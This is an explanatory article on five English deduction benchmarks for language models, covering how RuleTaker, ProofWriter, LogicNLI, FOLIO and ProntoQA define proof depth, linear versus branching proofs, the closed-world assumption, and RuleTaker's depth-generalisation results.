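# Linear and branching deduction in five benchmarks for language models: RuleTaker, ProofWriter, LogicNLI, FOLIO and ProntoQA

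## Deduction from stated premises and the five benchmarks

RuleTaker, ProofWriter, LogicNLI, FOLIO and ProntoQA are benchmarks for deduction in English, which means they are sets of test questions with known answers and a fixed way of scoring. They appeared between 2020 and 2022. Researchers use them to measure how well a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to process or produce language, can work out what follows from a given set of statements. Each question gives the model some premises and one further statement to judge. The benchmarks differ in the answers they allow, the range of logic they cover, the length and shape of the proofs, and whether a researcher can check the reasoning steps as well as the answer.

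Deduction is reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with induction, where someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. That conclusion may be wrong even if every observation is accurate. In the paper's example of deduction, "All apples are red" and "This fruit is an apple" imply that the fruit is red. The existence of green apples makes the first premise false, but the conclusion still follows from the premises.

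### From "Bob is big" to "Bob is green"

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker with an example about four people. Ten sentences describe Alan, Bob, Charlie and Dave, including "Bob is big" and "Bob is round". Four rules follow: big people are rough, anyone young and round is kind, anyone round and big is blue, and all rough people are green. The statement to judge is "Bob is green".

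None of the ten sentences gives Bob's colour, so the answer takes two steps. Bob is big, and big people are rough, so Bob is rough. All rough people are green, so Bob is green.

A fact is a sentence about a particular named thing, such as "Bob is big". A rule is a general conditional under which anything that meets its conditions also has some further property. The facts and rules together are the premises, which the papers also call the theory or the context. The answer must be based only on the premises.

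Both steps in the argument about Bob use modus ponens. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, which introduced ProntoQA, write it in symbols: from ∀x (f(x) → g(x)) and f(a), conclude g(a). If everything that is f is also g, and a is f, then a is g. Logicians often split this into two moves, first applying the general rule to Bob ("if Bob is big, then Bob is rough") and then drawing the consequence, but the literature on these benchmarks counts it as one. If a rule has several conditions, all of them must hold. Bob is round, but nothing in the premises implies that he is young, so the rule about kindness does not apply to him. The benchmarks differ on whether "Bob is kind" then counts as false or unknown.

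"Bob is rough" is an intermediate conclusion, a statement derived on the way to the answer and used in a later step. The depth of a proof is the number of rule applications on the longest path from the given facts to the conclusion, and many papers call each application a hop. "Bob is green" has depth 2. "Bob is blue" has depth 1, although its proof needs two facts, because a single rule uses both at once. "Bob is big" has depth 0 because it is a premise. One statement can also have several proofs. For example, "Charlie is green" is a given fact, but it also follows from "Charlie is big" by the same two steps that make Bob green. Clark and colleagues use the shallowest proof, which gives this statement depth 0. Depth does not show whether a proof is a single chain, like the one for "Bob is green", or has branches that meet.

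The proof about Bob uses one of the ten facts and two of the four rules. The rest are distractors, premises that the proof does not need. A RuleTaker theory typically has 15 to 20 sentences, of which between one and six are essential to any given proof. Much of the task is therefore selecting the right sentences, and a model that can apply a rule when shown it may still fail to find that rule among the others.

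All five benchmarks are based on first-order logic, the formal logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some" applied to things and their properties and relations. "Big people are rough" becomes ∀x (Big(x) → Rough(x)), and "The cat chases the dog" becomes a relation between two things. English is often ambiguous. Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) give the example of "or" in *FOLIO*, which sometimes allows both alternatives and sometimes doesn't. A formula has one meaning, so a computer program can work out mechanically what follows from it. Each RuleTaker theory was generated as formulas, and a program derived every consequence. Statements to ask about were then picked, and everything was turned into English with simple sentence templates, so the right answer to every question was known before any model saw it.

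The usual score is label accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's final answer is right. It is easy to compute and compare, but random guessing is right half the time on true-or-false questions. More recent models also write out a chain of thought, the reasoning steps before the answer. For Bob it might read "Bob is big, big people are rough, Bob is rough, rough people are green, Bob is green, true", and label accuracy would score only the final "true".

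### Why the premises contain all the knowledge needed

In 1959, long before language models, John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would deduce the immediate consequences of anything it was told and of what it already knew. Systems in that tradition needed their knowledge in a formal language, and translating it into one proved a major obstacle. Clark and colleagues presented RuleTaker as a way around this obstacle, because the model reasons over facts and rules in English without translating them into formulas. A closer forerunner of RuleTaker is Task 15 of bAbI, a set of artificial question-answering tasks, in which the model applies one general rule to one case. For example, given that sheep are afraid of wolves and that Gertrude is a sheep, it should conclude that Gertrude is afraid of wolves.

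Stating every premise also helps separate deduction from recalled knowledge, but a model may still recall the answer when the premises describe real things. Given "Fae is a cat" and "All cats are carnivores", a language model asked whether Fae is a carnivore could well answer correctly without the second premise, because its training text often mentions what cats eat. Saparov and He raise this problem with tests set in the real world, including mathematical word problems. ProntoQA's standard questions therefore replace nouns like "cat" with invented ones such as "wumpus", about which the model has no useful knowledge to recall.

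A low score can also be hard to interpret when questions depend on outside knowledge. *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) discusses two earlier collections, LogiQA and ReClor, whose questions require domain knowledge as well as logic. A model that does badly on them may be weak in logic or may not know the subject, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. LogicNLI, the paper's own benchmark, pairs names with adjectives at random, regardless of what the adjectives mean. RuleTaker does much the same, using a different small theory for each group of questions, so that big people may be rough in one and blue in another.

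FOLIO is the exception. People wrote its text, mostly in keeping with how the world is, so a well-informed model may already know some of the answers. However, where a conclusion depended on something too obvious for the writer to have mentioned, such as that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C then A is taller than C, it was added to the premises.

Clark and colleagues discuss a drawback of this strictness. People who read "Buildings have roofs" conclude that a house has a roof without being told that houses are buildings, but a test of pure deduction doesn't allow that inference. Clark and colleagues would like a system to be both rigorous and tolerant of small gaps that common sense can fill, and they acknowledge that these aims conflict. The five benchmarks favour rigour, so a good result on them is no evidence that a model fills such gaps sensibly.

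### The five side by side

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) introduced ProofWriter, which extends RuleTaker. The table gives the main features of each benchmark. A reference proof is a correct derivation, supplied with the question, that researchers can compare with the model's own.

| Benchmark | Authors and year | Size | Allowed answers | Who or what wrote the text | Greatest question depth | Reference proof |
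|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | Clark and colleagues, 2020 | Five sets of 100,000 questions | True, False | Program with templates | 5 | Yes |
| ProofWriter | Tafjord and colleagues, 2020 | Two versions, each with five sets of about 100,000 questions | True, False; one version adds Unknown | Program with templates | 5 | Yes, with intermediate conclusions |
| LogicNLI | Tian and colleagues, 2021 | 20,000 in the main set, over 30,000 in all | Entailment, Contradiction, Neutral, Paradox | Program, then manual revision | 5 in the main set, 10 in extra tests | Yes |
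| FOLIO | Han and colleagues, 2022 | 1,435 conclusions on 487 sets of premises | True, False, Unknown | Students and researchers, partly from logical templates | 7, by its own count | No; logical formulas and a machine-checked answer |
| ProntoQA | Saparov and He, 2022 | A generator; 400 questions per test setting | True, False | Program with a small grammar | 5 | Yes, exactly one per question |

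The benchmarks' sizes are less comparable than they look because many questions share the same premises. The deepest closed-world set in ProofWriter has 100,030 questions on 4,935 theories, or about twenty questions per theory. FOLIO has about three conclusions per set of premises. RuleTaker and ProofWriter also include smaller sets outside the main ones, such as 40,000 questions on theories that crowd workers reworded in freer English.

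The benchmarks also measure depth differently. ProofWriter's limit of 5 applies to its questions, while its theories have consequences as deep as 10. For statements that have no proof, Clark and colleagues derive a depth from the point at which the search for one fails, whereas Tafjord and colleagues, in their new versions, give such statements no depth. Han and colleagues sort their examples by a "reasoning depth" from 0 to 7, but FOLIO has no step-by-step proofs in which a reader could count rule applications as in RuleTaker, so a depth of 7 in FOLIO is not on the same scale as a depth of 5 in another benchmark.

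The figures come from each benchmark's own paper, since later summaries sometimes disagree with it. Liu and colleagues list FOLIO with 1,351 items and two possible answers, and they class LogicNLI and ProofWriter as based on examinations, though programs generated both. The original papers are not always consistent either. The training, validation and test portions of FOLIO add up to 1,430, five short of the stated total. Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) provide a second source on the proofs in RuleTaker. In *PRover*, they used the reference proofs in the RuleTaker data to train and score a model that produces a proof along with each answer.

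### Fine-tuning and prompting

Researchers have tested models on these benchmarks in two ways. One is fine-tuning, in which they take a model already trained on general text, adjust its parameters by training it on thousands of solved examples from the benchmark, and test it on questions they held back. This was the usual method in 2020 and 2021. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 70 per cent of each set of 100,000 questions and made sure that no theory appeared in both the training and the test portion. The model received the premises and the statement as one text and returned a single number, which counted as "true" if it was above zero. It wrote no reasoning, so the researchers could score only its answer. Tafjord and colleagues fine-tuned T5, which produces text, so they could train it to write out the proof as well.

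Prompting leaves the model unchanged. The tester puts the question in the model's input, alone or after a few solved examples, and reads the model's output. This has been the usual method since 2022 on both older and newer benchmarks. Saparov and He gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT, two general models from OpenAI, eight solved questions with their chains of thought, then a ninth to answer in the same way.

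Scores from the two conditions measure different things. A high score after fine-tuning shows that a model of that kind can learn the task from a large supply of examples, usually from the same generator as the test. It is harder to say exactly what the model has learned. Clark and colleagues claimed only that their models reproduced the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner, and left open whether the models were "reasoning". One precaution is to make the test differ from the training material, for example by using greater depth or new vocabulary. Tian and colleagues used 382 names and 379 adjectives in LogicNLI's training questions and a separate hundred of each in the test questions.

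A prompted model has not been fine-tuned on the benchmark, so its score reflects its general training and what it picks up from the examples in the prompt. It has to learn the benchmark's conventions from these sources too. Fine-tuning on RuleTaker teaches a model that unprovable statements count as false, whereas a prompted model may reasonably answer "unknown" unless the prompt makes the convention clear. General training may also include text similar to the test questions. Han and colleagues suspect that large models may have been trained on passages resembling the half of FOLIO that its writers based on Wikipedia. ProntoQA is less exposed to this problem because its generator can produce new questions for every test.

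FOLIO is the only one of the five benchmarks whose original paper used both fine-tuning and prompting. Han and colleagues fine-tuned several smaller models on its 1,001 training examples and prompted larger ones, including GPT-4, with either zero or eight examples. That training set is very small compared with RuleTaker's 70,000 examples, and they list FOLIO's small size as a limitation because it kept them from studying how the amount of training data affects the results.

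## What linear and branching mean

The proof that Bob is green is a single chain of two steps, so it is linear. "Branching" has three meanings. A proof can join conclusions that come from separate derivations. A search for a proof can reach a choice point, where several steps are valid but only some lead to the goal. An argument can also split into cases and show that a result holds whichever half of an "or" is true. The papers on the five benchmarks don't always distinguish these meanings. Tafjord and colleagues use "branch" to mean a path through the finished derivation, while Saparov and He use it for a point where the model has to choose between steps.

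### Steps, depth and joined conclusions

Suppose a theory has one fact, "Ann is calm", and three rules: calm people are kind, kind people are patient, and patient people are popular. To show that Ann is popular, a reasoner concludes that Ann is kind, then that she is patient, then that she is popular. This proof is linear, meaning that no step needs more than one intermediate conclusion.

A second theory has two facts, "Ann is calm" and "Ann is strong". Its rules are that calm people are kind, strong people are brave, and anyone kind and brave is popular. The proof that Ann is popular again has three steps, but the last one needs both "Ann is kind" and "Ann is brave", each derived without the other. This is a branching proof, and its last step is a join.

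The two proofs have the same number of steps but different depths. With 0 for a given fact, the depth of each conclusion follows from the depths of the statements its rule uses:

depth(conclusion) = 1 + max(depth of each condition)

In the first theory, "kind", "patient" and "popular" have depths 1, 2 and 3. In the second, "kind" and "brave" both have depth 1, so "popular" has depth 2. The number of steps also includes rule applications off the longest path. It equals the depth in a linear proof but can be much larger in a branching one. If every rule has two conditions and each condition needs its own derivation, a proof of depth d has 2^d − 1 steps, which is 3 at depth 2 and 31 at depth 5. RuleTaker's rules have one or two conditions, so a depth-5 proof could in principle have anywhere from 5 to 31 steps, although its small theories make the higher counts unlikely.

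In a chain, a model that has just written "Ann is kind" needs only that sentence and the right rule to continue. The second theory has a join, so the model has to set "Ann is kind" aside, derive "Ann is brave" from another fact, and then use both. It can do the two derivations in either order, so a checker that compares its proof line by line with a reference proof would wrongly reject a correct proof that uses the other order.

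Some proofs fall between linear and branching. If the last rule of the first theory were "anyone kind and patient is popular", the final step would need two intermediate conclusions, but "Ann is patient" comes from "Ann is kind", so there would still be only one line of derivation. The depth and the number of steps would both be 3, as in the plain chain. This counts as branching if "separately derived" means only that each conclusion needs its own step, but not if it means that neither derivation may use the other. FOLIO has an example in a story by Han and colleagues about an employee called James. The premises imply that James does not outperform others, which implies that he is not good at managing time. One of the conclusions to judge is that if James does not outperform others, then he exercises every week and is good at managing time. Showing that this is false requires both derived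 statements.

Shape is a property of a proof, and a question can have many proofs. Tafjord and colleagues found more than 3,000 for some questions in their deepest sets. If the second theory about Ann also contained the rule "strong people are popular", its three-step branching proof would still be correct, but there would also be a one-step proof. A question requires branching only if every proof of it has a join.

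### The proof that Charlie is quiet

The opening example in the ProofWriter paper is a linear proof that can easily look like a branching one. The theory includes the facts "Charlie is blue" and "Charlie is big". Three of its rules are that blue people are kind, kind people are young, and people who are both big and young are quiet. Charlie is blue, so he is kind, and because he is kind, he is young. Since he is also big, he is quiet. The proof has three steps and a depth of 3.

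Tafjord and colleagues define a proof as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows that never loop back. Its nodes are facts and rules. An arrow runs from a fact to a rule when the fact meets one of the rule's conditions, and from a rule to the fact it establishes. In Charlie's proof, two arrows enter the last rule, one from "Charlie is young" and one from "Charlie is big", so the diagram forks. But "Charlie is big" is a premise and only "Charlie is young" was derived, so no step needs two derived conclusions and the proof is linear.

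In the diagram, a proof is branching if arrows from at least two derived conclusions enter the same rule. A looser definition would count arrows from any two facts, derived or given. Charlie's proof would then be branching, and so would the one-step proof that Bob is blue because he is round and big. The looser definition accounts for the work of finding given facts, since a model has to find "Charlie is big" among the other sentences. But finding a sentence in the question is a different task from deriving it, so a claim that a benchmark contains branching proofs is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. Clark and colleagues give a similar example in RuleTaker. A lion is red and therefore young, and because it is young and cold, it visits the rabbit. This proof is a two-step chain with a given fact added at the second step.

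Charlie's proof would have a real join if the theory replaced the fact "Charlie is big" with the fact "Charlie is red" and the rule "red people are big". The last step would then need two derived conclusions, "Charlie is young" and "Charlie is big". The depth would still be 3 because the path through "kind" and "young" would still be the longest.

| Proof | Depth | Steps | Joins | Premises used |
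|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is green | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Ann is popular, as a chain | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Ann is popular, with a join | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Charlie is quiet | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Charlie is quiet, with "big" derived | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

None of these counts includes the work of establishing a negative condition. Charlie's theory also has the rule that anyone young and not kind is big. Under the closed-world assumption, a person is not kind if the premises do not prove that the person is kind. Tafjord and colleagues treat such a negated fact as an end point of the proof. If a theory with this rule states that Erin is young and gives no way to show that Erin is kind, the proof that Erin is big has one step and depth 1. But to be sure of that step, a reasoner has to rule out every way of proving that Erin is kind.

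### Choice points in the search

A finished proof contains only the steps it needs, but someone searching for a proof also finds valid steps that don't help prove the conclusion. In the RuleTaker theory about Alan, Bob, Charlie and Dave, four possible first steps each establish a new fact: Alan is green, Bob is rough, Bob is blue, and Charlie is rough. All four are valid, but only "Bob is rough" leads to "Bob is green".

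ProntoQA makes this kind of choice easy to study. In the example by Saparov and He, the question is whether Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous. Cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore. Two premises now apply: carnivores are not herbivorous, and carnivores are mammals. The first finishes the proof. The second leads to the conclusions that Fae is a mammal, warm-blooded, a vertebrate, an animal and multicellular, none of which help. The premises imply seven new statements about Fae, and the proof uses two of them. The proof is linear and has depth 2, but the search for it still has a choice point.

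A reasoner can recover from an unhelpful step here by going back, because new conclusions do not cancel earlier ones. After concluding that Fae is a mammal, it can still use the earlier conclusion that Fae is a carnivore. InstructGPT had difficulty going back, and its failed proofs most often first went wrong at a valid but unhelpful step.

The number of choice points also depends on the direction of the search. A reasoner working backwards from "Fae is not herbivorous" finds only one premise that could establish it, the one about carnivores. Only the premise about cats could establish that Fae is a carnivore, and "Fae is a cat" is given, so the backward search has no fork. This is because Saparov and He kept ProntoQA's hierarchies "linear", meaning that each category has at most one subcategory directly below it. They use the word for the hierarchy, although the resulting proofs are linear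 as well.

Another way to deal with choice points is to derive everything and then look for the answer. This takes little computation in these benchmarks. Theories in ProofWriter's deepest closed-world set have 9.8 consequences on average and at most 21. Saparov and He point out that deriving everything is much harder in mathematics, because far more valid steps are available at each point in a proof. They call the number of available steps the branching factor, which is unrelated to joins.

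A branching proof also has several valid next steps, but these do not necessarily form a choice point. In the second theory about Ann, a reasoner can begin with "Ann is kind" or "Ann is brave", and neither is a mistake because the proof needs both.

### Case splits and the six kinds of turkey

A case split starts from an "or". Suppose Ann is at home or at work, anyone at home has a phone, and anyone at work has a phone. To show that Ann has a phone, a reasoner assumes that she is at home and derives the result, then drops that assumption, assumes that she is at work and derives the result again. Since one of the two assumptions must be true, Ann has a phone. The diagram has two lines that meet, as in a join. But in a join both conclusions are true of Ann, whereas here each assumption holds only within its own case, and the reasoner doesn't learn where Ann is.

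A case split can be needed when a premise or a derived conclusion establishes that one of several things is true but not which one. An "or" in the condition of a rule doesn't require a case split. For example, LogicNLI has the rule "Static or large people are clever". If Anna is static, she is clever, whether or not she is large.

A good example is a FOLIO story based on Wikipedia's article about wild turkeys. The first premise lists six kinds: Eastern, Osceola, Gould's, Merriam's, Rio Grande and Ocellated. In the other premises, Tom is a wild turkey but is not any of the first five kinds. The conclusion to judge is that Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey, which is true.

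Most readers would solve this by elimination. Tom is a wild turkey, so he is one of the six kinds. He is not Eastern, which leaves five, and not Osceola, which leaves four, and so on until only Ocellated is left. Logicians call this move disjunctive syllogism, in which B follows from "A or B" and "not A". Each elimination combines the current list, an intermediate conclusion, with one given exclusion to produce a shorter list. The proof is a chain of six steps, made up of the first inference and five eliminations.

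Natural deduction, a standard family of proof systems that allow temporary assumptions, usually handles "or" differently, with a rule called the case split. The proof assumes each of the six kinds in turn. Assuming that Tom is Eastern contradicts a premise, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that Tom is Ocellated. The same happens for the next four kinds. The sixth assumption is itself that Tom is Ocellated. Since all six cases end with "Tom is Ocellated", the proof can conclude it without relying on any of the assumptions. The basic rule handles two alternatives at a time, so a fully written proof contains five nested splits.

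Whether the proof is a chain depends on what counts as a step. "Tom is neither a Merriam's nor a Rio Grande" combines two exclusions in one sentence. If extracting "Tom is not a Merriam's" counts as a step, that exclusion is an intermediate conclusion. Striking Merriam's off the list then needs two intermediate conclusions, the list and the exclusion, so the proof has a join by the strict definition.

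All of these are correct proofs of the same conclusion from the same premises, so whether the turkey question is linear depends on the proof system. FOLIO doesn't specify one, and its inference engine reports only whether a conclusion is True, False or Unknown. A later benchmark, ProofGrid, does specify a proof system. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), models write many of their proofs in NDL, a small natural-deduction language that the prompt explains, and a program checks them.

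### Where the five benchmarks fall

| Benchmark | Joins | Choice points | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | Possible, but not controlled | Yes | None |
| ProofWriter | Possible, but not controlled | Yes | None |
| LogicNLI | Possible; the worked example is a chain | Yes | None in the published examples |
| FOLIO | Yes, in some stories | Yes | Depends on the proof system |
| ProntoQA, 2022 version | None | Yes, and central to the results | None |

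RuleTaker's generator picks one or two conditions for each rule at random. It discards any theory whose consequences are not deep enough for the set it is building, but it doesn't check for joins. Clark and colleagues report accuracy by depth, so their results don't show whether joins made questions harder. Joins may be uncommon among the deepest questions, because RuleTaker's proofs typically have at most six essential sentences, and a depth-5 chain of one fact and five different rules already uses all six. This is weak evidence, because Clark and colleagues count a sentence as essential only if every proof of the statement uses it.

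ProofWriter has the same kinds of theory as RuleTaker, and its reference proofs include the intermediate conclusions, so a researcher could count the joins. Neither benchmark has rules whose conclusion is "A or B", which Clark and colleagues list as a possible extension.

ProofWriter's open-world version defines truth in a way that rules out case splits, even where first-order logic allows them. Suppose the rules say that big people are rough and that people who are not big are rough, and the premises do not settle whether Bob is big. In first-order logic Bob is rough, since he is either big or not big and is rough in both cases. But Tafjord and colleagues count a fact as true only if it is given or follows from a rule whose conditions are true. By that definition neither rule applies to Bob, so the answer is Unknown.

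In LogicNLI's worked example, the statement to judge is that Harold is grieving. Harold is distinct, and if anyone is distinct then Alan is grieving, so Alan is grieving. Alan is grieving if and only if Harold is alive, so Harold is alive. Anyone alive is neither grieving nor worrisome, so Harold is not grieving, and the statement contradicts the premises. This deduction is a chain, but the same theory has a rule with an "and" in its conditions, so other deductions could include joins. The Paradox label, for statements that the premises both prove and disprove, does not quite fit the three senses of branching. Tian and colleagues point out that a model must find at least two reasoning paths for this label, one to the statement and one to its negation. No rule has to combine the two results, because the model compares them to choose a label.

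FOLIO's stories vary more than those in the other benchmarks. James's story requires a chain of derived conclusions, while the turkey story depends on an "or". Han and colleagues also built part of the benchmark from logical templates, and the template they print includes premises of the form "Either S or A", which can prompt case splits.

ProntoQA shows most clearly why the senses need separating. Its proofs use only modus ponens with one condition per rule, so a join cannot occur, and there is no "or" to split on. These proofs are the most linear in the five benchmarks, but ProntoQA's best-known result is about branching in the search. A high score on ProntoQA would show that a model can avoid unhelpful steps along a chain, but not whether it can derive two things separately and combine them.

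Tests that vary depth and joins independently came later. Arkoudas and Batzoglou group all five benchmarks with datasets written in controlled English, and describe the deductions in such datasets as shallow compared with those in mathematics and formal logic.

### Why "depth 5" is not one unit

Four of the five benchmarks have a maximum depth of 5, but each calculates depth differently, so the figures are hard to compare.

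In RuleTaker, Clark and colleagues measure the depth of a provable statement by its shallowest proof. For any other statement, they use the shallowest branch at which the search for a proof fails. For example, the search for "Bob is kind" tries the rule about young and round people and stops when it finds nothing that makes Bob young. If several attempts fail, Clark and colleagues take the shallowest failure from each and use the deepest of these.

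ProofWriter's newer versions mark questions that have no proof "N/A" instead of depth 0. RuleTaker's deepest test set has 6,299 questions at depth 0 and 2,003 at depth 5. The closed-world ProofWriter test set of similar size has about 2,000 questions at each depth from 0 to 5 and a separate group of 8,000 unprovable ones. Roughly two thirds of RuleTaker's depth-0 questions therefore probably have no proof, and accuracy at that depth mostly measures whether a model can tell that a proof is missing.

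ProntoQA measures proofs by their number of steps. Saparov and He tested proofs of 1, 3 and 5 steps, and because the proofs are chains, the number of steps equals the depth. A 5-hop ProntoQA question always takes five rule applications in a row, while a depth-5 RuleTaker question takes at least five and may take more.

In LogicNLI, the number of hops comes from the number of rounds the generator runs, and one hop can cover more reasoning than a hop in another benchmark. For example, getting from "Harold is distinct" to "Alan is grieving" takes two steps in natural deduction, first inferring that someone is distinct and then applying the rule. Counted this way, the three hops that lead to the conclusion that Harold is not grieving become six steps.

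FOLIO's measure of depth differs most from the others. Han and colleagues count the premises needed to reach a conclusion, including facts. They report that four is the most common depth and that 28.7 per cent of examples need five or more. They give the maximum as 7 in one place and 8 in another. The count is also unclear in the turkey story, where the paper numbers six premises but describes the story as having five. All six are needed to show that Tom is Ocellated, but a single premise is enough to show that he is not Eastern. The third conclusion, that someone called Joey is a wild turkey, is Unknown because no premise mentions Joey, and it is hard to say how many premises an Unknown answer needs.

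If depth counted rule applications, the turkey proof would have a depth of only 1, because only its first premise is a general rule and the eliminations do not use it again. The proof that Charlie is quiet uses five premises (two facts and three rules). It has a depth of 3 in ProofWriter and would have a depth of 5 in FOLIO. The branching proof that Ann is popular also uses five premises, but its depth by rule applications is 2.

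## RuleTaker: true or false when everything unproved is false

RuleTaker allows only two answers, true or false, and Clark and colleagues count a statement as false when the premises leave it open. This choice affects how their program writes the questions and helps explain some odd results, including scores far below chance.

### How the program builds a theory and its questions

The program first draws a few names and properties at random from fixed pools. Half of the questions in each set concern people and properties, as in "Bob is big". The other half concern animals and also use relations such as "chases" and "likes". Half of each kind come with theories that contain "not". The program uses the chosen words to write between 1 and 16 facts and up to 9 rules. About a fifth of the rules name an individual, as in "If Bob is not green then Bob is nice", and the rest apply to anyone. No rule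 can refer to two unnamed individuals, so RuleTaker cannot express the rule that the father of someone's father is that person's grandfather.

Next, the program derives everything that follows by applying each rule whose conditions hold, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating until nothing new appears. In the theory about Alan, Bob, Charlie and Dave, the first round yields "Alan is green", "Bob is rough", "Bob is blue" and "Charlie is rough". The second round yields "Bob is green", and the third yields nothing. Four people and seven properties allow 28 simple statements. The theory gives 10 of them, 5 more follow, and the other 13 have no proof. Every RuleTaker theory allows fewer than 100 such statements, so the procedure always finishes quickly.

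There are five sets of questions, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. The deepest consequence in this theory has depth 2, so the theory could go into the set with maximum depth 2 but not into the next one, where every theory has at least one consequence of depth 3.

The program then chooses the questions. At each depth from 0 to the set's maximum, it takes one provable statement as a question with the answer "true". It also takes a conclusion proved at the same depth and adds "not", which makes a question with the answer "false". Then it writes an equal number of questions about statements with no proof. Some of these are conclusions of rules whose conditions fail, such as "Bob is kind", and some are other unproved statements, such as "Dave is young". The program adds "not" to half of them, which changes the right answer to "true". A theory in the deepest set can therefore supply up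 to 24 questions, of four kinds:

| Statement | What the premises prove | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is green | Bob is green | True |
| Bob is not green | Bob is green | False |
| Bob is kind | Nothing either way | False |
| Bob is not kind | Nothing either way | True |

Half of the answers are true, and "not" appears as often in true statements as in false ones. A model therefore gains nothing by always answering "true" or by looking for the word "not". This balance holds for a set as a whole, but not for the questions at each depth.

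Finally, the program turns the formulas into English. It has three templates for rules, which produce sentences like "If someone is young and round then they are kind", "All rough people are green" and "Big people are rough".

### When the lack of a proof settles the answer

One of the questions about the four people is whether Dave is blue. The premises describe Dave only as green and rough. The one rule that could make him blue applies to people who are round and big, and nothing shows that Dave is either. But no premise rules out his being blue, and being green doesn't prevent it, since Charlie is both. In ordinary first-order logic, the premises neither prove nor disprove that Dave is blue.

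RuleTaker's answer is "false" because of the closed-world assumption, under which anything that cannot be proved from the premises is false. The assumption makes sense when the premises are a complete record. If a company's staff list is complete and does not include Sarah, she does not work there. Under the open-world assumption, the list may have gaps, so her absence from it does not show whether she works there.

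Negation as failure is the matching rule of inference. If every attempt to prove a statement fails, its negation follows, so a proof can use a missing fact as a step. In one RuleTaker theory about animals, anyone who eats the bald eagle and does not eat the rabbit is furry, and anyone furry likes the cat. The rabbit eats the bald eagle. Nothing proves that the rabbit eats the rabbit, so the "does not" condition holds, and the rabbit is furry and likes the cat.

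A new premise can undo a conclusion of this kind, so logicians call the reasoning "non-monotonic". If the theory also included the fact that the rabbit eats the rabbit, the proof that it is furry would fail, and "The rabbit likes the cat" would become false. In first-order logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

Rules that use negation as failure can also be circular. Suppose that Bob is quiet if he is not kind, and kind if he is not quiet. Either he is quiet and not kind, or he is kind and not quiet, and the rules don't favor either outcome. RuleTaker's program discards theories with such circular rules, but a bug let a few through. Tafjord and colleagues later corrected this and other faults in the theories with "not" and added an open-world version.

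The convention can conflict with intuition, as in this example from Clark and colleagues. Given only "If my car does not have gas then it is not working", a model trained on RuleTaker concludes that the car is not working, because it cannot prove that the car has gas. Most people would say they don't know whether the car is working.

A wrong answer on such a question may therefore come from poor deduction or from following a different convention. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) separates the two causes by keeping the facts, rules and question fixed and changing only the stated treatment of missing information. In one example, a software service has passed its unit tests, and a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The premises do not mention approval. The claim that the service may go live is therefore unknown under the open-world assumption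 and false under the closed-world assumption.

Across six models, accuracy ranged from about 69% to almost 100% when the instructions were plainly closed-world. The hardest version was a mixed one, in which absence counts as false only for listed kinds of fact. Several models often answered "unknown" in that version even where the prompt said that absence meant false. The facts and rules were the same in every version, so these errors come mainly from misapplying the convention.

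The strongest current models can follow a stated convention for "not". *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested four readings of the word, including negation as failure. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly under all four, while three smaller open-weight models scored between 31% and 59% on negation as failure. These low scores do not carry over directly to RuleTaker, because three quarters of the paper's test programs contain circular dependencies through "not", which RuleTaker excludes.

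### Training to one depth and testing at another

In the main experiment, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of RoBERTa on each of the five sets. Each copy scored at least 99% on questions about new theories from its own set. The table shows the percentage of questions each copy answered correctly on the deepest set.

| Depth of question | Trained to depth 0 | Trained to depth 1 | Trained to depth 2 | Trained to depth 3 | Trained to depth 5 |
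|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

A model trained on questions up to depth 3 scored 97.6% on questions at depth 5, while one trained only up to depth 2 scored 37.2%. The experiment did not test questions deeper than 5, so the 97.6% result shows success only two steps beyond the training depth.

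Many of the scores for shallow training are well below the 50% that guessing would give. The model trained to depth 0 was trained only on questions it could answer by looking through the premises. For those questions, a statement was true if it was listed and false if it was not, and the model learned this as a general rule. "Bob is green" is not listed, so the model would answer "false" to it and "true" to "Bob is not green". Both answers are wrong, because the premises imply in two steps that Bob is green.

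The rule still gives the right answer for statements with no proof. But these become rare among deeper questions, because RuleTaker sets an unprovable statement's depth by the depth at which the search for a proof fails, and most searches fail early. At depth 5 nearly all the statements are provable, so a model that treats everything unlisted as false gets nearly all the questions wrong. Its 11.2% accuracy is probably close to the share of unprovable statements at that depth. The model trained to depth 2 also falls below chance at depths 4 and 5, probably because it treats statements as false when their proofs are too long for it.

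Later work shows that shallow training does not always fail in this way. Saha and colleagues used the same language model but also trained it on the reference proofs. This raised accuracy on the whole deepest set by about 15 percentage points after training to depth 0 and by 10 after training to depth 1. In *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation* (2021), PRobr, a model that also produces proofs, scored 97.7% on that set after training to depth 1, compared with 63.5% for RoBERTa.

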